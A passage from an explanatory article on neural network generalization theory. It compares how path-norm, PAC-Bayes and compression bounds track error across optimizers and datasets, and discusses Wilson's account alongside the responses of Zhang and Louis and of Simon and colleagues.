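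| Optimizer and learning rate | Path norm with few examples | Change as examples are added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | about 100,000 | steady fall |
| Adam, 0.01 | about 0.1 | rises and falls |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls about 10,000-fold |

A measure that varies a millionfold while the error stays about the same cannot determine the error. A PAC-Bayes measure based on the overall size of the trained weights (their distance from zero) was much less sensitive to the optimizer, but it gave nearly identical values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is far harder. The compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues is the tightest available and the one Wilson relies on. Zhang and Louis report that it also fails their tests, so a tight bound on one network's error can still be a poor guide to how the error changes.

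One measure did well, and it supports part of Wilson's view. The measure depends on the probability that randomly drawn weights fit the training set, which is the Bayesian evidence from the earlier section on proportional limits. The resulting PAC-Bayes bound ranked the three datasets correctly, roughly followed their learning curves and rose smoothly as the labels became noisier. This fits a 2022 experiment that Wilson cites, in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found a network with low loss. Such networks generalized about as well as trained ones, which suggests that solutions that generalize occupy much more of weight space than those that don't.

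If that holds for large networks, the path of training matters less for generalization than learning mechanics assumes. But drawing weights at random is far too slow to check this at scale. Zhang and Louis also calculated their successful bound with a Gaussian process, so the bound does not depend on the optimizer and describes a network that learns no features. It therefore cannot explain why trained networks' errors can fall faster than those of fixed kernels.

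Wilson names representation learning as the main thing that sets neural networks apart, but says it is not entirely clear why they learn representations so efficiently. Wilson also leaves open why transformers can learn new tasks from examples in their input, and why low-loss paths connect separately trained networks. Simon and colleagues cite Wilson and accept that networks are biased toward simple functions. They want to know how the architecture, the data and the training process produce that bias, which a bound calculated from a finished network's file size cannot explain.
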